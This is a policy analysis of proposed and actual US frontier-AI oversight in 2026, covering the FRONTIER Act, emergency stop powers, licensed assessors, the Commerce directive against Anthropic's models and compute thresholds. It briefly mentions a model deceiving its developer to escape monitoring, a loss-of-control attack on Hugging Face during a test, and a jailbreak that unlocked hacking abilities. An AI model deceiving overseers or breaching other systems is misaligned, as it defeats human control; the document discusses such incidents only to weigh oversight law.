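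## Bills that rely on audits and a power to stop a model

The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), the leading House bill on frontier AI, would let a developer release a model without prior approval. The developer would have to publish its safety rules, let outsiders check them, and report serious incidents. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the model only after finding that it threatened a catastrophe. Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced the bill (H.R. 9925) on July 23, 2026, and Trahan has since been rewriting it.

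### The state laws

Most of the bill's requirements come from California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares these three laws with an earlier federal draft. All three laws require large developers to publish a safety framework that explains how they look for catastrophic risks and what they do about them. Developers must also publish a report on each new model and notify the state of serious safety incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation in California and $3 million for repeat violations in the other two states.

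Laws like these require a company to follow the rules it has written, but they don't ensure that the rules are good. Illinois also requires independent audits, though it doesn't license the auditors. Virginia considered licensing them but chose a study instead.

### From the June draft to the July bill

Obernolte and Trahan's first federal version was the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft they released on June 4, 2026, which also covered subjects such as layoffs, AI education and research. The sponsors later split up the draft (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*), and the part on frontier models became the FRONTIER Act. The table compares that bill with the June draft, as described in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*.

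| Subject | June draft | July bill |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | CAISI | A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
| Who needs a licensed assessor | Every large developer | Only the very largest developers |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Power to stop a model | None listed | Emergency orders from the Secretary of Commerce |
| Whistleblowers | Protection against retaliation | No provision |
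| State laws displaced | Laws aimed at the development of AI models, for three years | Laws on catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits and incident reports, with no end date |

The power to stop a model is the most important addition. Under the June draft, officials could seek fines and injunctions against a developer that broke the rules, but they apparently could not have stopped a compliant developer from selling a dangerous model.

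The July bill also has a better definition of a reportable incident. The Future of Privacy Forum had noticed that the June draft left out cases where a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring. The July bill includes them if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and didn't happen in a test designed to provoke it.

According to Saxena, Trahan's office said the June draft would displace a California law on publishing summaries of training data and parts of another on watermarking AI content. Those laws would probably survive the July bill, which displaces only state rules about catastrophic risk. But the July bill's preemption would be permanent, while the June draft's would have expired after three years.

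The July clause bars states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in the three areas listed in the table. A state could argue that a law already in force isn't new, but the sponsors evidently disagree. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the July bill names the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of the clause's targets.

### What developers would publish and report

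Every frontier developer would have to publish a report on a new model before or when it releases the model. The report would cover the model's intended uses, any restrictions on it and the results of the developer's risk assessments. No official would have to read the report before the release. A developer that knowingly included false information could be fined up to $1 million a day for each violation.

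Large developers, which the bill defines by their revenue and AI spending, would also need a safety framework explaining how they set risk thresholds, protect their model weights, and decide whether to release a model or use it internally. They would have to follow the framework, and an outside auditor would check once a year whether they had. Developers would pay their auditors, but the fee couldn't depend on the audit's result.

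A developer could still change its framework, but it would have to publish a justification for any significant change within 30 days of making it. It could therefore loosen a rule, release a model that the old rule would have blocked, and explain the change a few weeks later.

Large developers would also have to register with the Under Secretary and pay a fee before developing or operating a frontier model. This requirement resembles a license, but developers would submit only names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the bill gives officials no power to reject a developer because its model is dangerous.

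Developers would have 72 hours to report an incident, starting when they had good reason to believe that it had occurred. Reportable incidents would include deception, theft of a model's weights, loss of control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk. If an incident could soon kill or seriously injure someone, the developer would have to alert law enforcement within 24 hours. Members of the public could also report incidents confidentially.

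These rules cover a company's internal use of its models, which S. 5616 and S. 2938 mostly do not. Every three months, large developers would normally send the Under Secretary a summary of the catastrophic risks from internal use. OpenAI would probably have had to report the July attack on Hugging Face as a loss of control.

The bill would stop states from writing their own rules on these subjects, but state attorneys general could enforce the federal rules by suing developers for penalties. A federal lawsuit over the same violations would put a state's suit on hold. Attorneys general could also choose to receive the incident reports.

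### Licensed assessors

The annual audit would check whether a company follows its framework. The very largest developers would also have to hire an independent assessor to judge whether the framework and the company's other precautions are good enough. The bill calls these assessors independent verification organizations.

To get a license, an assessor would send the Under Secretary a plan describing its tests and methods. The Under Secretary would have to find that the plan was adequate and that the assessor was independent of the AI industry. An assessor would lose its license if its methods became obsolete, or if models it had verified turned out to lack adequate safeguards. In the second case, it could keep the license by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer didn't make. This exception gives assessors a strong reason to document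 the problems they find, though it may also encourage them to include unnecessary warnings in their reports.

The assessor would judge whether the developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as enough precaution for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill would therefore allow more risk from a more useful model, unlike the fixed limits on risk that Wasil and colleagues proposed. An assessor who expected a model to speed up cancer research could accept a risk that would be unacceptable in a model for writing advertisements.

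Weighing benefits against risks is reasonable in principle, but it requires two very uncertain estimates instead of one, so two honest assessors could disagree about whether the same model passes. Developers would choose their own assessors, so they could look for one whose methods suited them. The Under Secretary could limit this by refusing to license assessors with lax methods.

Assessors would have access to staff, computer systems and unredacted records, and would report at least every six months. They would send each report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time. The developer would have 14 days to describe how it would respond to any recommendations. The assessor would then have seven days to state whether that response was adequate, and the developer would have to send this opinion to the Under Secretary. If the assessor later concluded that new information undermined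 a favorable finding, it would have to file another report within seven days.

The weak point of the U.S. House of Representatives text is that a court can fine a developer for denying access or failing to file its responses, but not for rejecting the assessor's advice. A developer could reply that it planned to do nothing, receive an opinion that this was inadequate, send that opinion to the government on time, and still comply with this part of the bill. The Under Secretary could order another assessment, but the government would generally need an emergency order to make the developer act on the assessor's advice.

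Assessors would also find it difficult to stay independent, because few companies are large enough to need an assessor and losing one client could ruin an assessor's business. The bill requires rules on conflicts of interest and an annual report from the Government Accountability Office on whether the assessors are independent.

Victims of a catastrophe could sue an assessor that had missed the danger only over death or serious physical injury, and they would need clear and convincing evidence of willful misconduct. Without some protection from lawsuits, firms might refuse to do assessments, because a single catastrophe could bankrupt them. But this protection is so broad that a careless assessor would risk little beyond losing its license.

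Assessments would also start slowly. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and developers would have to hire an assessor within a year after the first suitable one got its license. Even if officials licensed an assessor on the day they finished the rules, a developer could wait until about 18 months after enactment to hire one. The first report might come six months after that.

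### The emergency order

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". An order could cover the model's development, release or use inside the company. A narrower order could, for example, block certain customers or require a particular safeguard.

The Secretary would first issue a provisional order based on a preliminary judgment. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem beforehand, but the Secretary could skip this step if the danger left no time. The developer would then have 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary would have 30 days from that request to hold one and decide. The Secretary could choose the hearing officer. At the hearing, the government would have to support the order with "adequate evidence," a phrase the bill doesn't define.

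A provisional order would last at most 45 days. If the developer asked for a hearing, the order would end no later than seven days after the hearing decision. To keep the model suspended, the Secretary would have to issue a final order before the provisional one lapsed, with a written finding that the danger was real. A final order would last 90 days, and each renewal would need a new finding based on current facts. The Secretary could issue another provisional order only if the facts were materially different.

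Courts couldn't review a provisional order until the Secretary had issued a final one, except on constitutional claims. A developer could therefore lose up to 45 days of sales before a judge considered whether the evidence was good enough. Once the order was final, a federal court in Washington, D.C., could overturn it if it was arbitrary or unlawful, a standard that usually favors the government. Anyone who violated an order could be fined up to $10 million a day, and willful violators could face up to 10 years in prison.

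The scope of this power depends on the meaning of "imminent". The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" of large-scale death, injury or damage. Under a literal reading, a model that poses such a risk today would qualify, even if nobody expects the harm for years. A court might instead insist on the ordinary meaning of "imminent", which would let the Secretary suspend models in far fewer cases.

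The bill would also bar federal officials, including the president, from restricting a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk except through this procedure. If the Trump administration had relied on such a risk when it revoked public access to Anthropic's Fable in the summer of 2026, it would have had to issue an order under these rules, report it to Congress within three days and give the company a hearing on request. Officials could still act on other grounds, so they might avoid the procedure by describing the danger differently.

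An order would bind the developer, its affiliates and anyone who knowingly worked with them to evade it, but not someone who had already downloaded the model's weights and was using them independently.

### Would companies set their own standards?

Supporters of the bill argue that it focuses on the companies most likely to build dangerous models. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office says in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* that the bill would spare smaller companies unnecessary red tape. In the same announcement, Representative Scott Peters, a California Democrat, says he wants uniform safety standards in place of differing state rules. Representative Sam Liccardo, a Democrat whose district covers much of Silicon Valley, told Saxena that both large developers and safety advocates already support disclosure and third-party audits.

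A better argument for the design is that officials would need to act only when an incident report or an assessor gave them reason to, rather than decide about every new model, including harmless ones, as they would under licensing. Assessors would also examine, throughout the year, how a company works, so they might find a danger that a test just before release would miss.

But the design works only if someone finds the danger in time and the Secretary is willing to act. An assessor that thought a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary within 72 hours, but the bill wouldn't require the Secretary to do anything.

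Safety groups object that companies would write the standards they have to meet. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that one such group complained the June draft did too little. In September, ARI and its allies asked Senate leaders for binding standards written by the government. Under the FRONTIER Act, each company would choose its own thresholds for deciding that a model could cause a catastrophe, so a company that set high thresholds could truthfully report that its model had stayed below them.

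The July bill partly addresses this objection. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to issue minimum requirements for safety frameworks and would have to review them every year. If those requirements included thresholds, companies could no longer choose whatever numbers they liked. The assessors would also judge a framework by whether a model's benefits outweigh its risks, not by what the company had promised.

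The bill's main weakness is enforcement. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan describes the frameworks as "conforming to" the minimum requirements, but the bill's section on frameworks does not explicitly require them to conform, and the fines in that section are for violating the section itself. A court would probably conclude that Congress meant the minimum requirements to be binding, but adding one sentence to the bill would settle the matter.

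A commentator in *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* called the June draft "the best AI bill that Congress hasn't introduced yet". The praise may have been fair, since few other texts gave outsiders so much access to the companies. But access doesn't compel a company to change anything, and the July bill gives officials few options between an assessor's advice and an emergency order.

### Trahan's November revision

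On November 19, 2026, Trahan released an outline of a revised bill that would fill much of this gap. The Commerce Department would assign assessors to work on site at developers, so companies could no longer choose a lenient one. After notice and a hearing, officials could also order a developer to correct a problem without having to show that a catastrophe was imminent.

Corrective orders would bring the bill closer to ordinary safety regulation. Suppose an assessor found that a company protected its model weights poorly, but nobody was known to be trying to steal them. Under the July bill, the Secretary might struggle to call that an imminent catastrophe, and the company could leave its security unchanged. Under the revision, officials could order the company to improve it. Developers could still release models without approval, but they would have more reason to fix problems early.

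Assigning assessors also has drawbacks. The Commerce Department would gain influence over firms that are supposed to judge independently, and an administration friendly to one company could assign it a lenient assessor. An assessor that works on site for years may also come to sympathize with the people it examines. Regular rotation would reduce both problems.

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the revision would widen the duty to report incidents and require companies to disclose their work on self-improving AI and submit it to audits. Khanna's planned bill would ban some of this work, while Trahan would let it continue under closer observation. Trahan's approach seems more practical for the kinds of automation that AI companies already use every day.

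The revision would also replace the July bill's preemption clause with floor preemption, which displaces only weaker state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that someone would have to decide which state laws are more protective. Some cases would be easy. If the revision keeps the 72-hour deadline for incident reports, it would displace California's 15-day deadline, but a state could still require reports within 48 hours.

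Fines would be harder to compare. New York can impose up to $3 million for a repeat violation, while the July bill allows up to $1 million per violation for each day it continues. New York's penalty might be tougher for a one-day violation, and the federal penalty for a month-long one. If a court had to compare whole laws, it might also have to weigh a higher fine against a slower deadline. Companies could spend years in court finding out which rules applied to them, and one of the main reasons they wanted a federal law was to avoid that kind of uncertainty.

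Lau and colleagues reported on December 1 that Obernolte hadn't signed on to the changes and that Trahan may go ahead without him. The full text of the revision was still unpublished on November 29, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

### Other ways to stop a model

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. The Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep a working way to shut them down. Developers would have to report serious incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days, and the department could then order a slowdown or shutdown. Defying an emergency order could cost a company $20 million a day, twice the maximum in the FRONTIER Act.

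Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, but the bill might not cover such an attack. It applies to systems that a company offers to others and to incidents outside structured testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the attack began during a test, with a model OpenAI hadn't released.

The two bills could also conflict. The FRONTIER Act would make its own emergency procedure the only way to stop a model over an imminent catastrophic risk, unless another law expressly refers to that procedure. If Congress passed both bills without such a reference, Homeland Security might be unable to use its shutdown power in the cases it was meant for.

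In November, Representatives Sara Jacobs (D), Celeste Maloy (R) and Don Beyer (D) released an outline of a SAFE AI Act, according to Lau and colleagues. It is separate from Senator Warner's proposal of the same name.

Senate negotiators were reportedly working in September on a draft that would give developers a duty of care, which generally requires a company to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm. A court decides what was reasonable, so a company can't escape such a duty by writing itself a lenient framework. This is a good answer to the complaint that companies would set their own standards. But courts usually decide such cases after someone has been hurt, so the duty would work mainly by making companies afraid of being sued.

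AI companies have also made proposals. OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint proposes that the federal government adopt recent and pending state laws. Anthropic's draft bill, which became public in mid-October, would let only a federal judge order a model's suspension.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could stop a model immediately and a judge could review the evidence only later. Anthropic's approach would require a judge to review the evidence first. This would protect developers from an official who wanted to punish a company or help its rival, and Anthropic has an obvious interest in that protection after losing public access to Fable. It would also delay action against a dangerous model. Federal judges can issue temporary orders within hours in an emergency, but only if the government can quickly explain to someone with no technical training why the model is dangerous. If officials had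 only an ambiguous test result, the model would probably stay on the market while they looked for better evidence.

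## The case against a legal gate, and the voluntary reviews in its place

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that disclaimed any mandatory licensing of AI models. Ten days later, his Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license to let any foreigner use its two most advanced models. Opponents of licensing have long warned that the power to license models would favor the biggest companies, hurt open developers, slow the United States in its competition with China and let officials act arbitrarily. They gained new evidence that summer, although supporters of a licensing law can use much of it too.

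### Who gains from a license

Guha and colleagues worried in 2024 that the cost of a license would shield large companies from competition. By 2026, critics also worried about who writes the rules. Twenty-eight groups asked Trump on September 9 to publish the framework his officials had finished in August for reviewing new models. The signers ranged from Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute on the free-market right to Public Citizen and the Center for American Progress on the left. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) warns that sharing the framework only with the largest companies could "enable regulatory capture" and entrench their models.

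The fear is plausible. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that officials had shown industry a draft and that companies sent back edits. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House mostly left smaller and open-source developers out of the preview. Some of the companies under review therefore helped write the rules without input from most of the firms trying to catch up with them.

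This is a better argument against secrecy than against licensing, since a licensing law would be public. The coalition wanted the text partly so that Congress could draw on it. The National Artificial Intelligence Association, a trade group, doesn't reject government review either in its *Response to WH Executive Order*. In that statement, its chief executive, Caleb Max, asks for a framework that can "work for companies of all sizes" and for one federal standard in place of the state laws.

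Supporters of licensing answer the complaint about cost with exemptions, such as the $1 billion spending threshold in the Center for AI Policy's 2025 draft. But an exemption can also put a developer at a disadvantage, because a bank choosing between two models may prefer the one that the government has examined. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reports that some developers of open models fear this. A law could reduce the problem by letting exempt developers volunteer for review at a low fee.

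### Open models

An approval rule threatens developers of open models more than anyone else because they can't meet some of the usual conditions, such as being able to shut a model down. Mowshowitz therefore read the Center for AI Policy's 2024 draft as a ban on open high-concern models.

The administration largely sided with the open developers. Its August framework excludes open models and states that nothing in it restricts them after release, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The exemption may not last, since sources told Mitchell (*SCOOP*, 2026) that officials had told companies they were considering adding open models later.

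Supporters of licensing reply that a review that exempts open models misses the releases nobody can undo. Nolan also points out that the exemption covers the open Chinese models that worry Washington most, from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI.

A license requirement wouldn't reach those models either. A company in Beijing can publish weights without U.S. government approval, and Americans can download them. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy says the framework was never the right tool for such models. Opponents can fairly say that a license would restrict American open models and leave users with Chinese ones. Supporters can still make the narrower claim that only a rule that applied before release could keep an American open model from spreading if it were more dangerous than anything already public.

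### The race with China

Trump has made the argument about China himself. He was due to sign a broader version of the June order on May 21 but postponed the signing, and Axios' *AI+ Government* quotes him saying he "didn't want to do anything to get in the way of that lead." *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that his former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders called him before he postponed it. The draft asked for 90 days of government access before release, and the final order cut this to 30, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

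The administration had made the same argument a year earlier. In May 2025 the Commerce Department announced it would rescind a Biden-era rule on AI exports because the rule "would have stifled American innovation".

How much a review would slow American companies depends on what they can do with the model while they wait. If a review delays only sales, engineers can keep using the finished model to build the next one. The August framework would reportedly limit employees' access to a model during the 30 days, so it could slow research as well. A month's delay could matter more in frontier AI than in most industries, because a company might release several models a year and face the wait each time.

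Supporters of licensing reply that a lead is worth little if the other side can steal it. Smith wanted licenses for data centers and training runs mainly so that the government could require good security. The administration accepted a version of this reasoning when it acted against Anthropic. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's briefing *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the administration's directive cited the risk that foreign military intelligence services, such as China's or Russia's, would use the company's models. Competition with China can therefore be a reason to release a model quickly or to hold it back, depending on what an adversary would gain from it.

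### Officials without criteria

The fourth argument is that officials might make decisions for political reasons. Juan Londoño, a policy analyst at the Cato Institute, warned that giving them a say in who gets early access could "open the door to potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration.

He had an obvious example in the Pentagon, which had labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to loosen its models' limits on autonomous weapons. The dispute also reached CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, which lost its new director, Collin Burns, after four days. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, officials pushed him out, and the White House had reportedly been concerned about his ties to Anthropic, where he used to work.

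Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute called the August framework a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" and expected it to be more arbitrary than anything Biden had done. Neil Chilson, who had attacked the Center for AI Policy's draft in 2024, accepted that the government might need to classify its tests but told Mitchell there was "no good reason to hide how the program works." Theresa Payton, a White House official under George W. Bush, said nobody really understood what would get a model penalized.

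These critics describe power exercised without a statute, and supporters of licensing respond by proposing one. Romney's S. 5616, for example, sets a deadline for reviews and allows appeals. Representative Trahan, whose FRONTIER Act requires no approval before release, argued that oversight "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned".

This addresses the complaint about procedure but not the one about criteria. Congress can order an agency to publish a standard but can't ensure that the standard is good. Researchers dispute whether current tests can separate safe models from dangerous ones, and if the tests can't, an official with a deadline would still have to guess.

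### What the June order provides

Voluntary testing was common before the order. In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give CAISI access to their models before release, while OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their agreements from 2024. By then, the center had completed more than 40 assessments.

Trump's order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, signed on June 2 (Khan dates it a day earlier), gave the leading role to the security agencies instead. The director of the NSA decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified benchmark of their hacking abilities. A model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would presumably fall outside the order.

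The developer of a covered model may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", which the government helps to choose. That release can come well before the public one, although news reports often described the period as 30 days before public release. For example, a company might give the model to hospitals and utilities two months before the public. The order doesn't set the interval between the two releases. Because 30 days is a maximum, a company could also give the government only one day of access.

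The order directs the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to design the framework with developers. It gives the National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent agency, only a consulting role, and it doesn't name one agency to do the testing.

The order also attaches no consequence to a bad result. It contains no passing score, no power to delay a release and no duty to fix what the testers find. Refusing to take part carries no penalty either, so the order is weaker than the participation rule in Hawley and Blumenthal's S. 2938.

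Early access gives the government time to prepare. The order also creates a clearinghouse where agencies, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure can find software flaws and distribute repairs. Senator Warner's S. 5061 has a similar aim but makes early access compulsory.

### Eighteen days without Fable and Mythos

On June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required a license before the company could let any foreign person use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including foreigners on its own staff in the United States. The letter didn't bar Americans, but Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from the rest at short notice, so it shut both models down for everyone.

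Commerce used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a license for particular transactions. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the department often sends such letters to chip companies about specific customers in China. No previous letter had been nearly as broad as this one.

The letter gave two legal grounds. A 2018 law, the Export Control Reform Act, lets Commerce put interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation covers exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries of concern. Mayer Brown found several weaknesses in this reasoning:

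- Commerce had never before treated an AI model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as controlled technology.
- A customer who uses a model over the internet receives its answers, not the model. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce had told companies that remote access to cloud software is not an export.
- Congress was considering a bill to let Commerce regulate remote access, which suggests that lawmakers thought it lacked that power.
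- The rule on military intelligence applies to particular countries, but the letter covered every foreigner in the world.

The government never published its reasons. According to press reports that Mayer Brown cites, an American company had told officials that researchers could bypass safeguards and use the models' full hacking abilities, including finding unknown software flaws and writing code to exploit them.

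Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) gives a much milder account. It describes a demonstration the company saw, in which the technique found a few minor, known flaws. According to Anthropic, other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find such flaws without any special technique. The company had a strong incentive to play the finding down, and the government's silence made Anthropic's account hard to check. Mayer Brown considered the concern about foreign intelligence services plausible, given press reports about the models.

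Anthropic's stronger argument was that if one narrow jailbreak justified a recall, nearly every frontier model would have to come off the market. It believes no developer can yet make a model fully resistant to jailbreaking. Such a standard wouldn't help officials decide which models to recall. Officials may have had a narrower rule in mind, such as one covering only models with exceptional hacking skills, but the companies had no way of knowing.

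The suspension ended in two steps. On June 26, Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the license requirement for Mythos 5, but not for Fable 5. On June 30, he wrote that a license was "no longer required" for either model, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

By then a customer with employees in Canada, Legion LegalTech, had sued to overturn the directive, arguing in part that Commerce had exceeded its powers. The withdrawal probably left the court little to decide. If so, Commerce's legal theory remains untested, and the department could try it again.

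### The unpublished framework

The June order gave officials 60 days to design the voluntary framework. A White House official told reporters on August 3 that officials had met the deadline, but did not disclose the framework's contents, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day, officials went through the text with a few companies, which were not allowed to scan or photograph it. The public's information about the framework comes from people who were briefed.

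By these accounts, the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose national security risks, but it doesn't clearly define either term. One source told Axios that the definition amounts to telling companies they know when they are making a frontier model. Several officials from different parts of the administration would share responsibility for the review. It was also unclear who would count as a trusted partner and whether foreign governments could qualify.

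During the review, the model would stay in a high-security environment that logs everyone who uses it. These measures and the limit on employees' access would restrict internal use to some extent. But the framework reportedly has no process for reporting incidents publicly, although it was finished just after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face.

Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation requested the text under the Freedom of Information Act, arguing that a final agency decision is a public record. The White House hadn't published it by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

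### The September accord

On September 29, Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed a short public text, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's new name for AI). Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists what each company should have: controls on its models during training and deployment, an internal team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor, and a board committee to make sure problems get fixed.

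The accord covers more dangers than the June order. The controls should address biological and chemical threats as well as hacking, and stop a company's own models from breaking into other systems. But the accord shifts checking from the government to the companies. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord doesn't appoint a common auditor or set a single testing method. It also creates no new legal duties, so a company could legally release a model that its auditor considered unsafe.

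Trump called the accord "morally binding" and told reporters he was seeing "tremendous self-policing", according to Hindustan Times' *Self-policing, internal checks*. According to the text, Congress or regulators might later turn the measures into law.

On December 3, officials and the companies agreed on deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that each company is to hire an outside auditor and form its internal team by December 31, and to have minimum standards for its controls by January 31, 2027. The companies will also "aim" to have their board committees meet by then. Even if the companies meet these deadlines, the auditors will have had little time to examine anything before the new Congress takes up the subject.

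### Does the United States already license AI models?

The Center for American Progress argues that Trump has taken control of the standards models must meet, who gets them early and when companies may release them. It concedes that no single step amounts to licensing but thinks that together they do.

Its best evidence besides the suspension is OpenAI's GPT-5.6. OpenAI had planned an open launch for June 26, but at the government's request it released the model only to a small group of partners, which Sam Altman called "bad news". On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI to launch the model broadly. OpenAI described a request, not an order, but it came while Anthropic's models were still under the directive. The Center for American Progress infers that OpenAI had taken note of the directive, which seems likely.

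The review may instead be as voluntary as the administration says, and the suspension may have been a single emergency measure. Mayer Brown says Commerce may have wanted only to contain these models' hacking abilities, without claiming authority over AI models in general. Companies may also cooperate because they want to be in the government's "good graces", as a source told Axios. Federal contractors and regulated firms usually want the same.

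The Center for American Progress also sees a stark contradiction between the June order's disclaimer and the directive that followed. The directive didn't violate the order's terms, though it may have violated its spirit. The disclaimer provides that nothing "in this section" authorizes mandatory licensing, and a later section preserves the powers agencies already have under other laws, including the one Commerce relied on.

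The suspension looks more like a stop power than a license, because officials acted on something they learned after Fable was already on the market. The handling of GPT-5.6 was closer to an approval rule, since OpenAI waited for approval before launching. But OpenAI could have launched without it and broken no law that anyone has identified. Open models, and apparently many companies with less advanced systems, don't face even an informal review.

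The claim goes too far if it means that every frontier model needs permission, but it is about right for a large company with a closed model that is good at hacking. Such a company knows that Commerce once shut down a rival's product overnight and can't tell what would make Commerce do so again, so ignoring a request to wait would be reckless.

Thierer treats this as a warning against licensing. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but wants Congress to replace the informal system with a temporary power to restrict models, subject to disclosure and court review. Anthropic also wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, through a statutory process "grounded in technical facts". Under a law requiring disclosure and court review, Commerce would have had to disclose its evidence in June, and a judge could have examined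 whether GPT-5.5 found the same flaws.

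## Which models and companies the proposals cover

S. 5616, S. 2938 and the FRONTIER Act all apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. They differ on which operations count, whether the developer's size matters and who may change the threshold. Other proposals rely on lists of dangerous capabilities or on how much a company spends.

| Proposal | What brings a model or developer under the rules | Who may change it |
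|---|---|---|
| S. 5616 | More than 10^26 operations, in a model that is general-purpose or designed for biology, chemistry, nuclear or cyber work | Congress, with recommendations from the Commerce Secretary at least every two years |
| S. 2938 | More than 10^26 operations | The Energy Secretary proposes a new definition, and Congress must enact a joint resolution |
| Great American AI Act (June draft) | More than 10^26 operations and over $50 million in revenue | CAISI recommends updates every year from 2028 |
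| FRONTIER Act, basic duties | More than 10^26 operations | Under Secretary of Commerce, upward only |
| FRONTIER Act, large developers | The same, plus over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over 36 months | Under Secretary, upward only |
| FRONTIER Act, very large developers | The same, plus over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over 36 months | Under Secretary, upward only |
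| S. 5061 | Capabilities on an official list | The Artificial Intelligence Risk Board |
| Center for AI Policy, 2024 draft | Four levels of concern, based on compute at first, then on benchmark scores and dangerous capabilities | The agency's Administrator |
| Center for AI Policy, 2025 draft | The largest general-purpose systems, from developers that spend at least $1 billion on training | The agency's Administrator |

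The pause in the Sanders-Casar bill would start at 10^25 operations, below the 10^26 that state lawmakers have mostly chosen. Utah's HB 286 combined the 10^26 threshold with heavier duties for developers earning at least $500 million a year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill died in the state Senate after the White House opposed it.

The FRONTIER figures here come from the July bill, because Trahan's November revision exists only in outline.

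### Who may change the numbers

Under S. 2938, the Energy Secretary could propose a new definition that doesn't mention compute. But the definition couldn't take effect until "a joint resolution approving the rule is enacted into law", and a joint resolution goes through the same steps as an ordinary bill. Under S. 5616, the Commerce Secretary could only recommend changes, based on whether models can pose chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks. The two bills are similar in practice because neither guarantees a vote on the Secretary's proposal.

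The FRONTIER Act lets the Under Secretary raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation and requires the Under Secretary to consider doing so at least every two years. Nothing in the U.S. House of Representatives text lets the Under Secretary lower them. The sponsors presumably wanted to protect small companies from an agency that keeps expanding its reach. But the Under Secretary must also aim for a level that includes every model presenting catastrophic risk, taking account of "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency". Better algorithms let developers build a dangerous model with less compute, which is a reason to lower the compute threshold, but that would require a new law from Congress.

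By contrast, the Center for AI Policy's drafts let the Administrator change every technical threshold. A possible compromise would let officials lower a threshold for a year or two, after which the change would lapse unless Congress confirmed it.

### Which operations count

A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter (one of the model's weights) for each token, or small piece of text, in the training data. A model with 500 billion parameters would therefore cross 10^26 operations after training on about 34 trillion tokens.

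That estimate covers only the first stage of training. Developers then improve a model with reinforcement learning, rewarding good results on tasks it attempts. Suppose a company uses 9 x 10^25 operations for the first stage and 3 x 10^25 for reinforcement learning. The FRONTIER Act expressly counts both, so the model is over the threshold. S. 5616 refers to the "total quantity of compute power", which probably has the same effect. S. 2938 doesn't mention later training, so the company could argue that its model stayed under the threshold.

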